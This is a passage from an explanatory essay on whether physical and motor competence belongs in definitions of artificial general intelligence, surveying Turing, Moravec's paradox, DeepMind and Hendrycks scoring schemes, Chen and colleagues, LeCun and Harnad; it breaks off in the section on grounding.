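# Whether physical competence belongs in the definition of general intelligence

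## What the question is and how physical tasks left the definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Researchers, companies and governments use the term but disagree on which abilities count. One long-running disagreement is over whether physical ability should. For example, a system might prove theorems that working mathematicians had failed to prove but, when connected to a robot, be unable to make a pot of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and people disagree on whether it would be generally intelligent. The coffee task is an old proposal for testing AGI, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

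Some people answer yes, because the mathematics was the part that required intelligence. Others answer no, because a "general" intelligence should be able to do what nearly any adult can do, including making the coffee. Others would rather ask how much paid work the system could take over.

### Three questions that people run together

"Does AGI need a body?" can be a causal, definitional or practical question, and people who argue about it often switch between the three.

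The causal claim is that a machine must have a body in order to *become* intelligent. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put it about as plainly as anyone has. Looking back over a billion years of evolution in *Robots That Rove*, he wrote that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility", and he concluded by analogy that mobile robots were the likeliest route to common sense in machines. Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), leaned the other way. He proposed to build a machine with something like a child's mind and then educate it, and he granted that it would have no legs and could not go out to fill the coal scuttle. He did not think this mattered much. Helen Keller's example, he wrote, shows that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. (Keller is a shakier example than she looks. She could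 neither see nor hear, but she learned language through her hands.)

The definitional claim is that physical competence, meaning the ability to achieve goals by moving a body and handling objects in the real world, is part of what "general intelligence" means. The practical claim is that physical competence greatly changes how AI systems affect the economy, science and human safety.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A machine might need years in a robot body to learn common sense and then meet a definition of AGI that covers only written work. Another might learn everything it knows from text and fall short of a definition that includes fixing a sink. And someone can exclude plumbing from the definition of AGI while still expecting a shortage of robot plumbers to hold back the economy for decades.

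The dispute about definitions mostly concerns the definitional and practical claims. The causal claim is still an open scientific question, but it has lost some of its force since language models appeared. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues, in an interview with George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that learning to predict the next word in a text demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. That is evidence that a machine can develop much of general intelligence without limbs, but not that it can develop all of it. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that many who study biological intelligence doubt that anyone can separate its "cognitive" side from the rest and capture it in a machine with no body.

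### Bodies, control and hardware

A cognitive task, such as writing, proving theorems or planning, is one whose result does not depend on moving a body or objects. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. A character in a physics simulator is embodied in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only exchanges text.

Motor control is the software side of physical competence. It continuously turns sensor readings and a goal into movement commands. When a robot picks up a mug, the control software calculates how far each joint should turn, compares the camera image with the plan, and tightens the grip if the mug starts to slide. The motors, joints, fingers and touch sensors are hardware, and even good software cannot do much with a hand that lacks touch sensors.

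Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is useful in arguments about intelligence because it changes the controller but keeps the machine. If a person can make the coffee with a given robot and the robot's own software cannot, then the arms and fingers were good enough and the problem is the control. Without such a trial, the failure in the stranger's kitchen could have come from a limit of the system that proved the theorems or from a bad gripper.

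### Turing's line, and the founders who ignored it

The separation of mind from body in this field predates both the term AGI and any serious robot. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two players in another room, one a machine and the other a human, and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw it as an advantage that the game draws "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players. They may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

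Turing wrote that there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. These examples all concern hardware, and none involves a skill like threading a needle or carrying a tray through a crowd, where much of the work happens in the nervous system. He separated physical from intellectual abilities in general, but he gave a good reason to ignore only a machine's appearance and speed, and hardly any reason to ignore motor control. Later in the same paper, he even guessed that only a very small fraction of the brain's storage serves the higher types of thinking and that most of it probably holds visual impressions.

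The founders of AI research did not keep to his line. Mitchell recalls two of their predictions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, one that could read Shakespeare and play office politics but also grease a car and have a fight.

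### Moravec's paradox

Moravec (1991) recounts the history from the roboticists' side in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that the "thinking" programs could collect information from the world directly. The reasoning programs worked at roughly the speed and standard of first-year college students. To the researchers' surprise, the best robot-control programs took hours to find and lift a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, performing far worse than a six-month-old child. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and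 move the pieces on an ordinary board was complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's paradox is the name for this pattern: machines find much adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a small child.

Moravec explained it by evolution. The survival of human beings and their ancestors has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and in that time natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both very efficiently. Rational thought of the kind that chess needs is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People fail to see this because the old skills seem ordinary when all humans and most animals have them, and because nothing was better than humans at the new ones until computers arrived. Moravec's example is the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent several years on it by hand in the nineteenth century and published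 707 digits, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months of testing.

He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. These figures are rough. He estimated the brain's computing power by comparing cells in the retina with computer vision programs and scaling the result up to the whole brain.

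The evolutionary story explains well why people misjudged the difficulty, but it turned out to be a poor guide to when the difficulty would end. Moravec thought a general-purpose robot would need about a billion operations per second, and he expected the first ones between 2000 and 2010, doing jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Ordinary computers reached that speed roughly on schedule but the robots did not appear, so computing speed cannot have been the only thing missing.

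Moravec's paradox is about how hard reasoning is for machines compared with perception and movement, so it doesn't settle what "AGI" should mean, though both sides can draw on it. Moravec thought that AI's success in imitating rational thought covered only about a millionth of the problem, and on that view a definition without seeing and moving leaves out nearly everything. But the same history also shows that machines can easily have reasoning or movement without the other, which someone could take as a reason to give them separate names.

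### How the definition narrowed

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he warned of an arms race between states whose factories could run and even copy themselves. He defined advanced AGI as systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of a human mind in nearly "any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

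Gubrud's definition is partly physical. Flying an airplane is motor control, since the system takes in instrument readings and sends commands to the rudder and flaps. But the airplane supplies the body, and Gubrud asked only for something to replace the human *brain* in the operation. He did not require humanlike hands, consciousness, or any other competence that is not strictly relevant to the application. The system must still be able to run the mine, because of what he wanted the term for. He thought that human fatigue, mistakes and resistance to orders had limited how fast the Cold War powers could develop weapons, and a machine that could only write reports about mining would not remove that limit.

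The term reached computer scientists separately, through Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts that they popularised it from 2001 for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This definition doesn't include a robot body, but the dispute at the time was about narrow systems and hardly touched on bodies. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else, and some researchers felt that their field had forgotten its original goal. Goertzel told Musser that in those years people took you for "a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines.

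Mitchell describes what followed as a retreat. Researchers found that a program that wins at chess is much easier to build than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and the definition of AGI "was adjusted accordingly" to cover only cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Mitchell takes "most" to exclude physical jobs, though the phrase does not specify which work is excluded. She told Scientific American that the definition then narrowed again, from cognitive tasks in general to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection (the remote-worker standard). In Science Friday's radio segment *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said more bluntly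 that the companies promise machines that do everything humans do and then "put a caveat on it", so that mending your pipes or reroofing your house does not count.

A retreat from disappointing robotics only partly explains why physical tasks left the definition. The sequence of events is right, and there is some support for the motive, since Morris and colleagues mention that robots lag behind when they argue for leaving physical tasks out. But Turing separated physical from intellectual abilities before there were any robots, and Legg and Goertzel had a different aim. Even if every company had dropped physical tasks purely because its robots were embarrassing, the narrower definition could still be the better one.

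### What makes one definition better than another

An obvious test of a definition of AGI is whether it matches common usage. Turing rejected this test for the word "think" because it implied that a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. For AGI, a poll would not even produce a winning definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of AGI definitions, begins by observing that none is agreed, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist. Usage still matters somewhat, because people who hear that a machine matches human ability have some right to feel misled if they later find out that it cannot carry a box upstairs.

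A definition of AGI should also let people find out whether a given system meets it. Cognitive definitions have a clear advantage here, because an examiner can check a proof or a computer program with little effort and repeat the test a thousand times. A trial in a kitchen requires a kitchen and a robot, and the result depends on the robot as well as the software. But people may measure what is easy and then read too much into the result. Mitchell pointed out to Scientific American that a machine that passes the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could do.

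Both tests involve value judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that definitions of AGI are presented as technical when they are partly choices about what to value. That criticism applies here, because a definition that includes writing a legal brief but excludes building a roof reflects a judgement about which human abilities count as intelligence. The fact that briefs are convenient to score does not justify that judgement.

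The most important test of a definition is whether it is useful for prediction. Morris and colleagues think the concept of AGI matters because people attach goals, forecasts and risks to it. If so, a good definition picks out the systems that would have the effects people are aiming for, forecasting or worried about. Laws raise the same issue. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible", and that the choice of definition could affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

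Different predictions favour different definitions. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over the writing of software needs a definition with no robots in it. If AGI also had to make coffee, it might not be declared until long after AI could do that work. For someone who wants to know when a mine could run with nobody in it, as Gubrud did, a purely cognitive definition would be met too early. How much too early depends on how quickly capable robots follow.

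## The case for defining AGI by cognitive tasks alone

On the cognitive view, a system that can do the mental work of a capable adult is an AGI, whether or not it can do physical tasks such as making coffee. People who hold this view can accept that capable robots may come years later, and can care a good deal about when they come, but they think those robots should go by another name.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

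Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The third is that a definition should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. They treat metacognition, a system's handling of its own thinking, as essential to generality. Examples include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.

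They offer two short reasons for leaving out physical tasks: most definitions already focus on non-physical ones, and physical abilities seem to lag behind the rest. The appeal to other definitions carries little weight, because those definitions are what people are arguing about. (The exception they single out comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who proposed five tasks for an AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.)

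The lag in robotics is also a weak reason by itself to leave physical competence out of the definition. Language models have been bad at storing new memories too, and hardly anyone would drop memory from general intelligence for that reason. But the lag does matter for prediction, because if AGI had to include robotics, people would need another term for machines that can already do desk work but not physical work.

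Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. They keep this question separate from the definition because another of their principles is to judge a system by its capabilities, not by the process that produced them.

"Levels of AGI" concedes that the ability to perform physical tasks increases a system's generality, but says it is not a prerequisite for AGI. This is coherent if generality comes in degrees. Speaking four languages makes a person more versatile than speaking two, but nobody needs four to count as a competent speaker. However, the paper's own scale cannot record the extra generality. It ranks systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", but sorts them by breadth into only two columns, narrow and general, and the general column covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks". A system that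 matched the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks would be a "Competent AGI", and it would stay in the same cell if it then learned carpentry.

Two of the other principles in Morris and colleagues' paper fit awkwardly with the third. They ask for test tasks that people value in real life, even when those tasks are hard to score automatically, and cooking a meal and lifting a patient out of bed seem to qualify. They also want to credit a system for what it could do, whether or not it has been deployed. By that principle, a system that could control a robot well once connected to one would already have motor control, even if nobody had built the robot. A definition could then include the software side of physical competence and ignore the hardware, but Morris and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

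### A score for the mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive view to score AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It chooses which abilities to include using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results.

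CHC theory is based on factor analysis. Psychologists give many different tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are also good at mazes and jigsaw puzzles, they infer a shared ability behind all three. The theory arranges these abilities in layers, with broad ones such as visual processing above narrow ones such as spatial scanning.

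Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains and gave each of them 10 points out of 100:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storage of long-term memories
- retrieval of long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on cognitive tasks and counts a system that scores 100% as an AGI. It gave GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 4 points out of 10 for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories.

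They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to score the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor.)

The scheme leaves out motor skill but still tests a good deal of knowledge about the physical world. The system must say what happens if a glass bottle is dropped on concrete, and whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. In a task called embodied reasoning, it must pick the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, so the scheme is not easy for a system that is only good with words. An AGI in this sense could recognise the coffee pot, remember where the cups were and plan the steps in order, but it might still be unable to pour the coffee.

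Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They specify that these include physical tasks, "unlike AGI". This separate term is a good practical defence of the narrow definition. People worried about mass unemployment can ask when Replacement AI will come, and people worried about machines doing AI research can ask about something else, without stretching "AGI" to cover either question. The defence depends on people keeping the two terms apart, and few people outside the field have heard of "Replacement AI".

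### People who lose movement and keep their intelligence

The argument so far has been about what is convenient to measure and name. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in machine learning, linguistics and philosophy make a stronger claim about intelligence itself. They answer yes to the question in their title, so they have to explain why it doesn't matter that language models have no bodies.

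The commentary works from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulating a definition, according to a passage a reader quotes under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). In Erika Johnson's University of California account, the commentary holds that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind, or superhuman ability. It sorts the accumulated evidence into tiers. The lowest is passing as human in conversation, and the next consists of olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Its standards are meant to require no more of a machine than of a person.

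Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require a body, in a reply reproduced in a reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. An entity that answered every question accurately but never moved would also strike people as profoundly intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, with no loss of intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor capabilities are "separable from general intelligence", and that the demand for a body is an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI.

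Hawking's case shows only that a mind can be generally intelligent without being able to move. An ability can be part of intelligence without being necessary for it. People who lose their sight or hearing keep their intelligence, and some people with severe amnesia cannot form new long-term memories but still reason and converse well. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless give 10 points each to visual processing, auditory processing and long-term memory storage. If paralysis showed that movement is no part of intelligence, the same reasoning would exclude those three domains, which nobody proposes. Excluding them would give GPT-5 47 of the remaining 70 points, or 67% instead of 57% (calculated from the published scores).

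Chen and colleagues are not committed to the ten domains, so they could accept that no single one of these abilities is necessary. That leaves open how many a system can lack at once and still be generally intelligent. Hawking had lost nearly all movement, but he could see, hear and remember, so his case does not show whether a system with several such gaps would qualify.

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that carry commands to the muscles. Hawking developed it in his early twenties, after two decades of ordinary walking, writing and handling things, so he was more like a robot whose motors have failed than like a controller that never learned to move anything. Cerebral palsy is a closer comparison to such a controller, because it involves damage to the developing brain that disrupts control of the limbs. Many people who have it are of ordinary or high intelligence. It is a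 better example than Hawking because it shows that an excellent mind can coexist with bad motor control as well as with a failing body.

Even so, motor control's separability from other abilities doesn't settle whether it belongs to general intelligence, because abilities that everyone accepts as cognitive are also separable from one another. A dyslexic child, for example, may be good at arithmetic. Requiring each ability to be inseparable from the others would exclude all of them.

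Readers of the Daily Nous post raised a related objection. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story objected that this definition already takes humans as its standard, so it is odd to dismiss the demand for a human ability as anthropocentric. The alien on the radio might be intelligent and still lack *general* intelligence under that definition. Will Conner also accused them of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". He added that hardly any expert requires a *human* body, since many people are willing to call some molluscs intelligent.

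Story and Conner are right that the argument slides from intelligence to general intelligence. The alien, the brain in the vat and the silent oracle persuade people that something is intelligent, but they don't show how broad an intelligence has to be to count as general. However, Story also assumes that motor control is one of the "core cognitive abilities", which Chen and colleagues would presumably deny. Even if motor control were cognitive, a system without it might still meet Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks.

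The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the reliance on behaviour for a different reason. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could give suitable answers to anything typed at it, yet no one would call the table intelligent. This is a problem for the oracle example, but it does not support requiring a body, because a look-up table could also store movement commands.

Johnson also reports the example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Humans cannot do this but are still generally intelligent, so a general intelligence can lack a particular motor skill. The example does not show that it can lack all motor skills, which would be a much larger gap.

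The argument from paralysis therefore supports Morris and colleagues' claim that physical ability adds generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. It does not show that motor control is something other than intelligence.

### Movement on the psychologists' own list

CHC theory has a historical bias towards mental work, so it may not be a neutral way to decide the question, even though the psychologists who developed it were describing people and had no stake in robots. Patrick Kyllonen, in a survey of ability taxonomies for the OECD, traces the tradition to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 analysed how scores on various tests, most of them resembling schoolwork, were correlated. The models that grew out of his work share a strong general factor, which accounts for 30 to 70% of the variation between people.

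Factor analysis also relies entirely on variation between people. If nearly every adult can pour coffee without spilling, scores on a pouring test will barely differ, and factor analysis will reveal little about that ability. Moravec thought that people overlook the difficulty of seeing and moving because everyone can do both. A theory of abilities based on differences between people may omit such skills for the same reason.

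Even so, the standard catalogue of CHC abilities, set out in several editions by the psychologists Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew, includes physical ones: psychomotor ability (moving the body with precision, coordination or strength), kinesthetic ability (sensing the position and movement of one's own limbs) and tactile ability (making sense of what one touches). These are less well established than abilities such as reasoning, and ordinary intelligence tests rarely score them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, among the limitations of their scheme, that they deliberately excluded kinesthetic abilities. But they attribute those abilities to a rival theory, Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences, and do not mention that CHC theory includes them too, even though McGrew is one of their co-authors.

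A definition of AGI need not include the whole catalogue. Smell is in it, for example, and few people would refuse to call a system an AGI because it could not tell scents apart. But a scheme presented as following the theory needs a reason for each departure, and "the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" is not quite the right reason. Visual processing also depends on a sensor, the camera, yet it gets 10 points because working out what is in a picture is mental work. Working out from pressure on the fingertips that a mug is about to slip, and deciding how much to tighten the grip, are similar kinds of mental work.

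The speed domain further blurs the line between cognitive and physical tasks. It includes simple reaction time, choice reaction time and "pointer fluency", which is the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. In the sample task for pointer fluency, the system uses the mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. Each of the three abilities counts for 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them. Drawing circles with a mouse is a simple form of motor control, because the system has to see where the pointer is, compare that with where it should be, and correct the movement. The best defence of including pointer fluency is that the test needs only a computer, not a robot. But that defence, roughly like the remote-worker standard, separates tasks by whether they can be done on a computer rather than by whether they are cognitive.

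### Motor control in DeepMind's newer list

Google DeepMind's more recent work also includes motor control in general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors again include Morris and Legg, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech, thoughts and actions. Under actions, the paper lists computer control, tool use and motor control (the ability to control a body or robotic actuators). It presents the whole taxonomy as abilities that a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit".

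This is not a reversal, because they still describe the subject as cognition and expect that some aspects of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant to machines. They also write that producing an output well is a partly separate ability from choosing what to produce. By this reasoning, planning how to make the coffee belongs to other faculties, such as reasoning and executive functions, and only pouring it belongs to generation.

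It is unclear how far this separation holds for movement. A person can decide to make coffee and have someone else make it. But when the mug starts to slide, the person chooses how hard to grip and grips within the same fraction of a second, so it is hard to say where the deciding stops. Burnell and colleagues separate planning from execution, which still includes the control software, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to separate the mind from its motors and sensors. Testing the mind separately in that sense requires trials that keep the robot the same and change only who controls it.

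The two groups also disagree about speed. Burnell and colleagues note that response speed doesn't fit perfectly as a cognitive faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they would measure it alongside their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of the score. Neither group gives touch much attention. Burnell and colleagues say it could be highly useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they leave it out of their detailed taxonomy because its importance for intelligent behaviour is uncertain.

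They set a strict condition for generality: a system that lags behind humans in any one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Whether a system with no motor control would fail this condition depends on how an examiner combines the scores, which they leave open. For illustration, suppose the examiner gave equal weight to the four kinds of generation, and within actions to the three kinds of action. Motor control would then be one twelfth of the faculty, and a system that was flawless at everything else would score about 92% for generation. Examiners would compare that result with the scores of a broad sample of adults. Most adults can both write a sentence and pick up a cup, so the system might fall below the median if the writing tests were easy and above it if they were hard.

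### What an added physical domain does to the score

If someone adds *k* physical domains to the ten in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, weights all domains equally, and scores the model at zero on the new ones, a score of *S* becomes 10*S* / (10 + *k*). With one new domain, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 570 / 11, or 51.8%. Three new domains would correspond to the psychomotor, kinesthetic and tactile abilities in the CHC catalogue. The first row of the table gives the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the other rows are calculated from them using this formula.

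| Physical domains added | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | A system with full marks on the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% | 100% |
| One | 24.5% | 51.8% | 90.9% |
| Two | 22.5% | 47.5% | 83.3% |
| Three | 20.8% | 43.8% | 76.9% |

The zeros are an assumption, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not try either model on a robot. They also chose the equal weights, which they say are one of many possible configurations. The 57% figure does not measure the current frontier. In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

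The choice makes a modest difference for GPT-5. Adding one physical domain lowers its score by about 5 points, compared with the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Every row leads to the same conclusion about whether AGI had arrived by 2025.

The definitions differ most in the last column. A system with full marks on the original ten domains is an AGI by the published definition. If one physical domain were added, the same system without motor control would score about 91%, and no improvement in reasoning or memory could raise that score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a failure of this kind. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store long-term memories, which they describe as functionally impaired by a form of amnesia. The system without motor control would be impaired by a form of paralysis. On the cognitive view, this would limit what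 it could do in a kitchen, for example, but would not reduce its general intelligence.

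## The case for requiring physical competence

People who think an AGI must have physical competence give four main reasons. Some say that "general" has to cover physical tasks because people do so many of them, and some say that skilled movement is itself a difficult form of intelligence. Others think that a machine cannot understand the world without acting in it, and others think that only a real-world test can show whether a machine is intelligent or has just learned the answers.

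### Whether "general" can leave out the hands

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, writes in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a "true AGI must be general across all domains", and that any complete definition must at least include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Most adults can do these things or could learn to. Together with cleaning, building, nursing and driving, they take up a large part of human life, so a system that meets a definition without them seems very versatile but still specialized.

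Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Hassabis's definition of general intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks is not general, partly because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

But Goldfeder and colleagues only partly support Spiegel's case, because they want to drop the term AGI rather than add locomotion to its definition. They argue that humans are not general either, because evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and left them bad at most other things. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, and no training would make him as good at echolocation as the animals that rely on it.

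They ask that a definition be feasible, consistent and assessable. A definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because a system with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many things. One that covers only human tasks may be feasible, but calling it "general" is inconsistent. Spiegel's "all domains" would be infeasible if he meant it literally, and inconsistent if he meant all *human* domains, whether or not those include car repair.

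In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialists to win, so they would not want the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. (Their definition still mentions "any task humans can do", which presumably includes the laundry.)

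A defender of the cognitive view can reply that every usable definition has to limit its scope. Even people who work on robots accept this. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) states that generality is always relative to a stated scope, a performance standard and a budget of resources. A system can be general within cognitive tasks, just as a general practitioner is general within medicine. This reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it requires people to state the scope, which the term "AGI" alone does not do.

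Hassabis and Elon Musk have defended human generality with an argument that makes motor control harder to exclude from general intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two replied that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is general: it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time and memory, so they can manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems. But if Hassabis and Musk are right, a general learner should be able to learn to control a robot arm once someone connected one, because motor control is also a computation. If it couldn't, it would lack some ability to learn, not only the equipment.

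Goldfeder and colleagues separate definitions that require an AI to do tasks from those that require it to learn to do them. The argument from breadth is stronger for the learning definitions, which require only that an AI could pick up a physical skill at roughly the rate a person would, given suitable hardware and some practice. The AI would not need to come with a robot or be able to lay bricks from the start.

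### A house cat and a ten-year-old

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper on adaptable intelligence and Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, has long argued that machines lack an important kind of intelligence that animals and children have. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that language models can pass the bar exam but "can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year old". He said they also can't learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can learn in one shot. He connected this with Moravec's paradox.

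In remarks to the Observer, quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, LeCun compares the size of GPT-4 with that of a cat's brain. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly consists of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun treats a connection as equivalent to a parameter and concludes that "maybe we are at the size of a cat". He then asks why the systems are not as smart as a cat, which can remember, understand the physical world and plan complex actions.

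LeCun blames robots' failures at physical tasks on their limited intelligence, not their bodies. "It's not because we can't build a robot", he says in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. "It's just that we can't get them to be smart enough." If he is right, a definition that excludes physical tasks omits a part of intelligence that machines lack.

LeCun has since updated the comparison. In 2024 he said that language models can't really reason and certainly can't plan. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* summarises a later talk in which he acknowledged that AI systems win mathematics olympiads, but still pointed to the lack of reliable domestic robots and said that a house cat can deal with the complexity of physical reality, while computers cannot yet. He made the same comparison at a summit in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old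 has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), and added that there were no "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but their developers needed vastly more driving data than a teenager gets in 20 hours, so his point about the speed of learning still stands.

Motor control involves perceiving, predicting and choosing actions to reach a goal, which is a good reason to count it as a form of intelligence. LeCun's argument from the failure of robots adds little to this case, because a task can be hard for engineers without requiring intelligence. For example, nobody can build a machine that does everything a liver does, but people don't consider livers intelligent.

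A cat moves skillfully and understands a good deal about shelves and mice, but nobody thinks it has human-level general intelligence. Physical skill is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, and the example of the cat doesn't help to show that such skill is necessary.

LeCun's examples also combine several abilities. Driving requires little dexterity, since the driver has only a steering wheel and a few pedals, and LeCun is impressed by how quickly a 17-year-old learns to drive. An examiner could test fast learning on a computer, for instance by measuring how long a system takes to master an unfamiliar game. He thinks machines mainly lack a "world model", which lets an animal imagine the result of an action before taking it. Imagining results and choosing between them is planning, which the cognitive view already includes. A purely cognitive definition could therefore include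 much of what LeCun admires in the cat, but not the moment-by-moment control of movement.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, address the objection that physical competence is "robotics rather than AGI". They reply that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract learning, planning and reasoning. They say early AI researchers worked on those abstractions for decades and oversimplified the problem by removing the difficult parts and the ways the parts depend on each other. For example, a system cannot plan a route unless it knows which routes are feasible for its body, which depends on things like headroom and how much weight the floor can bear.

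The reply works against anyone who excludes motor control because it is "low-level", since seeing is low-level in the same way and most cognitive definitions include it. The example of the route is weaker because it shows only that a planner needs knowledge about bodies, not that it needs skill in moving one. A structural engineer can calculate from a desk whether a floor will bear a given weight.

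### Whether understanding has to come from action

A more ambitious argument is that a machine without a body cannot really understand anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it a well-known form around 1990. He compared a machine that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters that the person can't read. Harnad argued that for the symbols to mean anything to the machine, some of them must be connected to things in the world through perception and action, which philosophers call grounding. He therefore proposed replacing Turing's typed conversation with a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything that people can do in the world of objects and other people, in a way that people cannot tell apart from a human.

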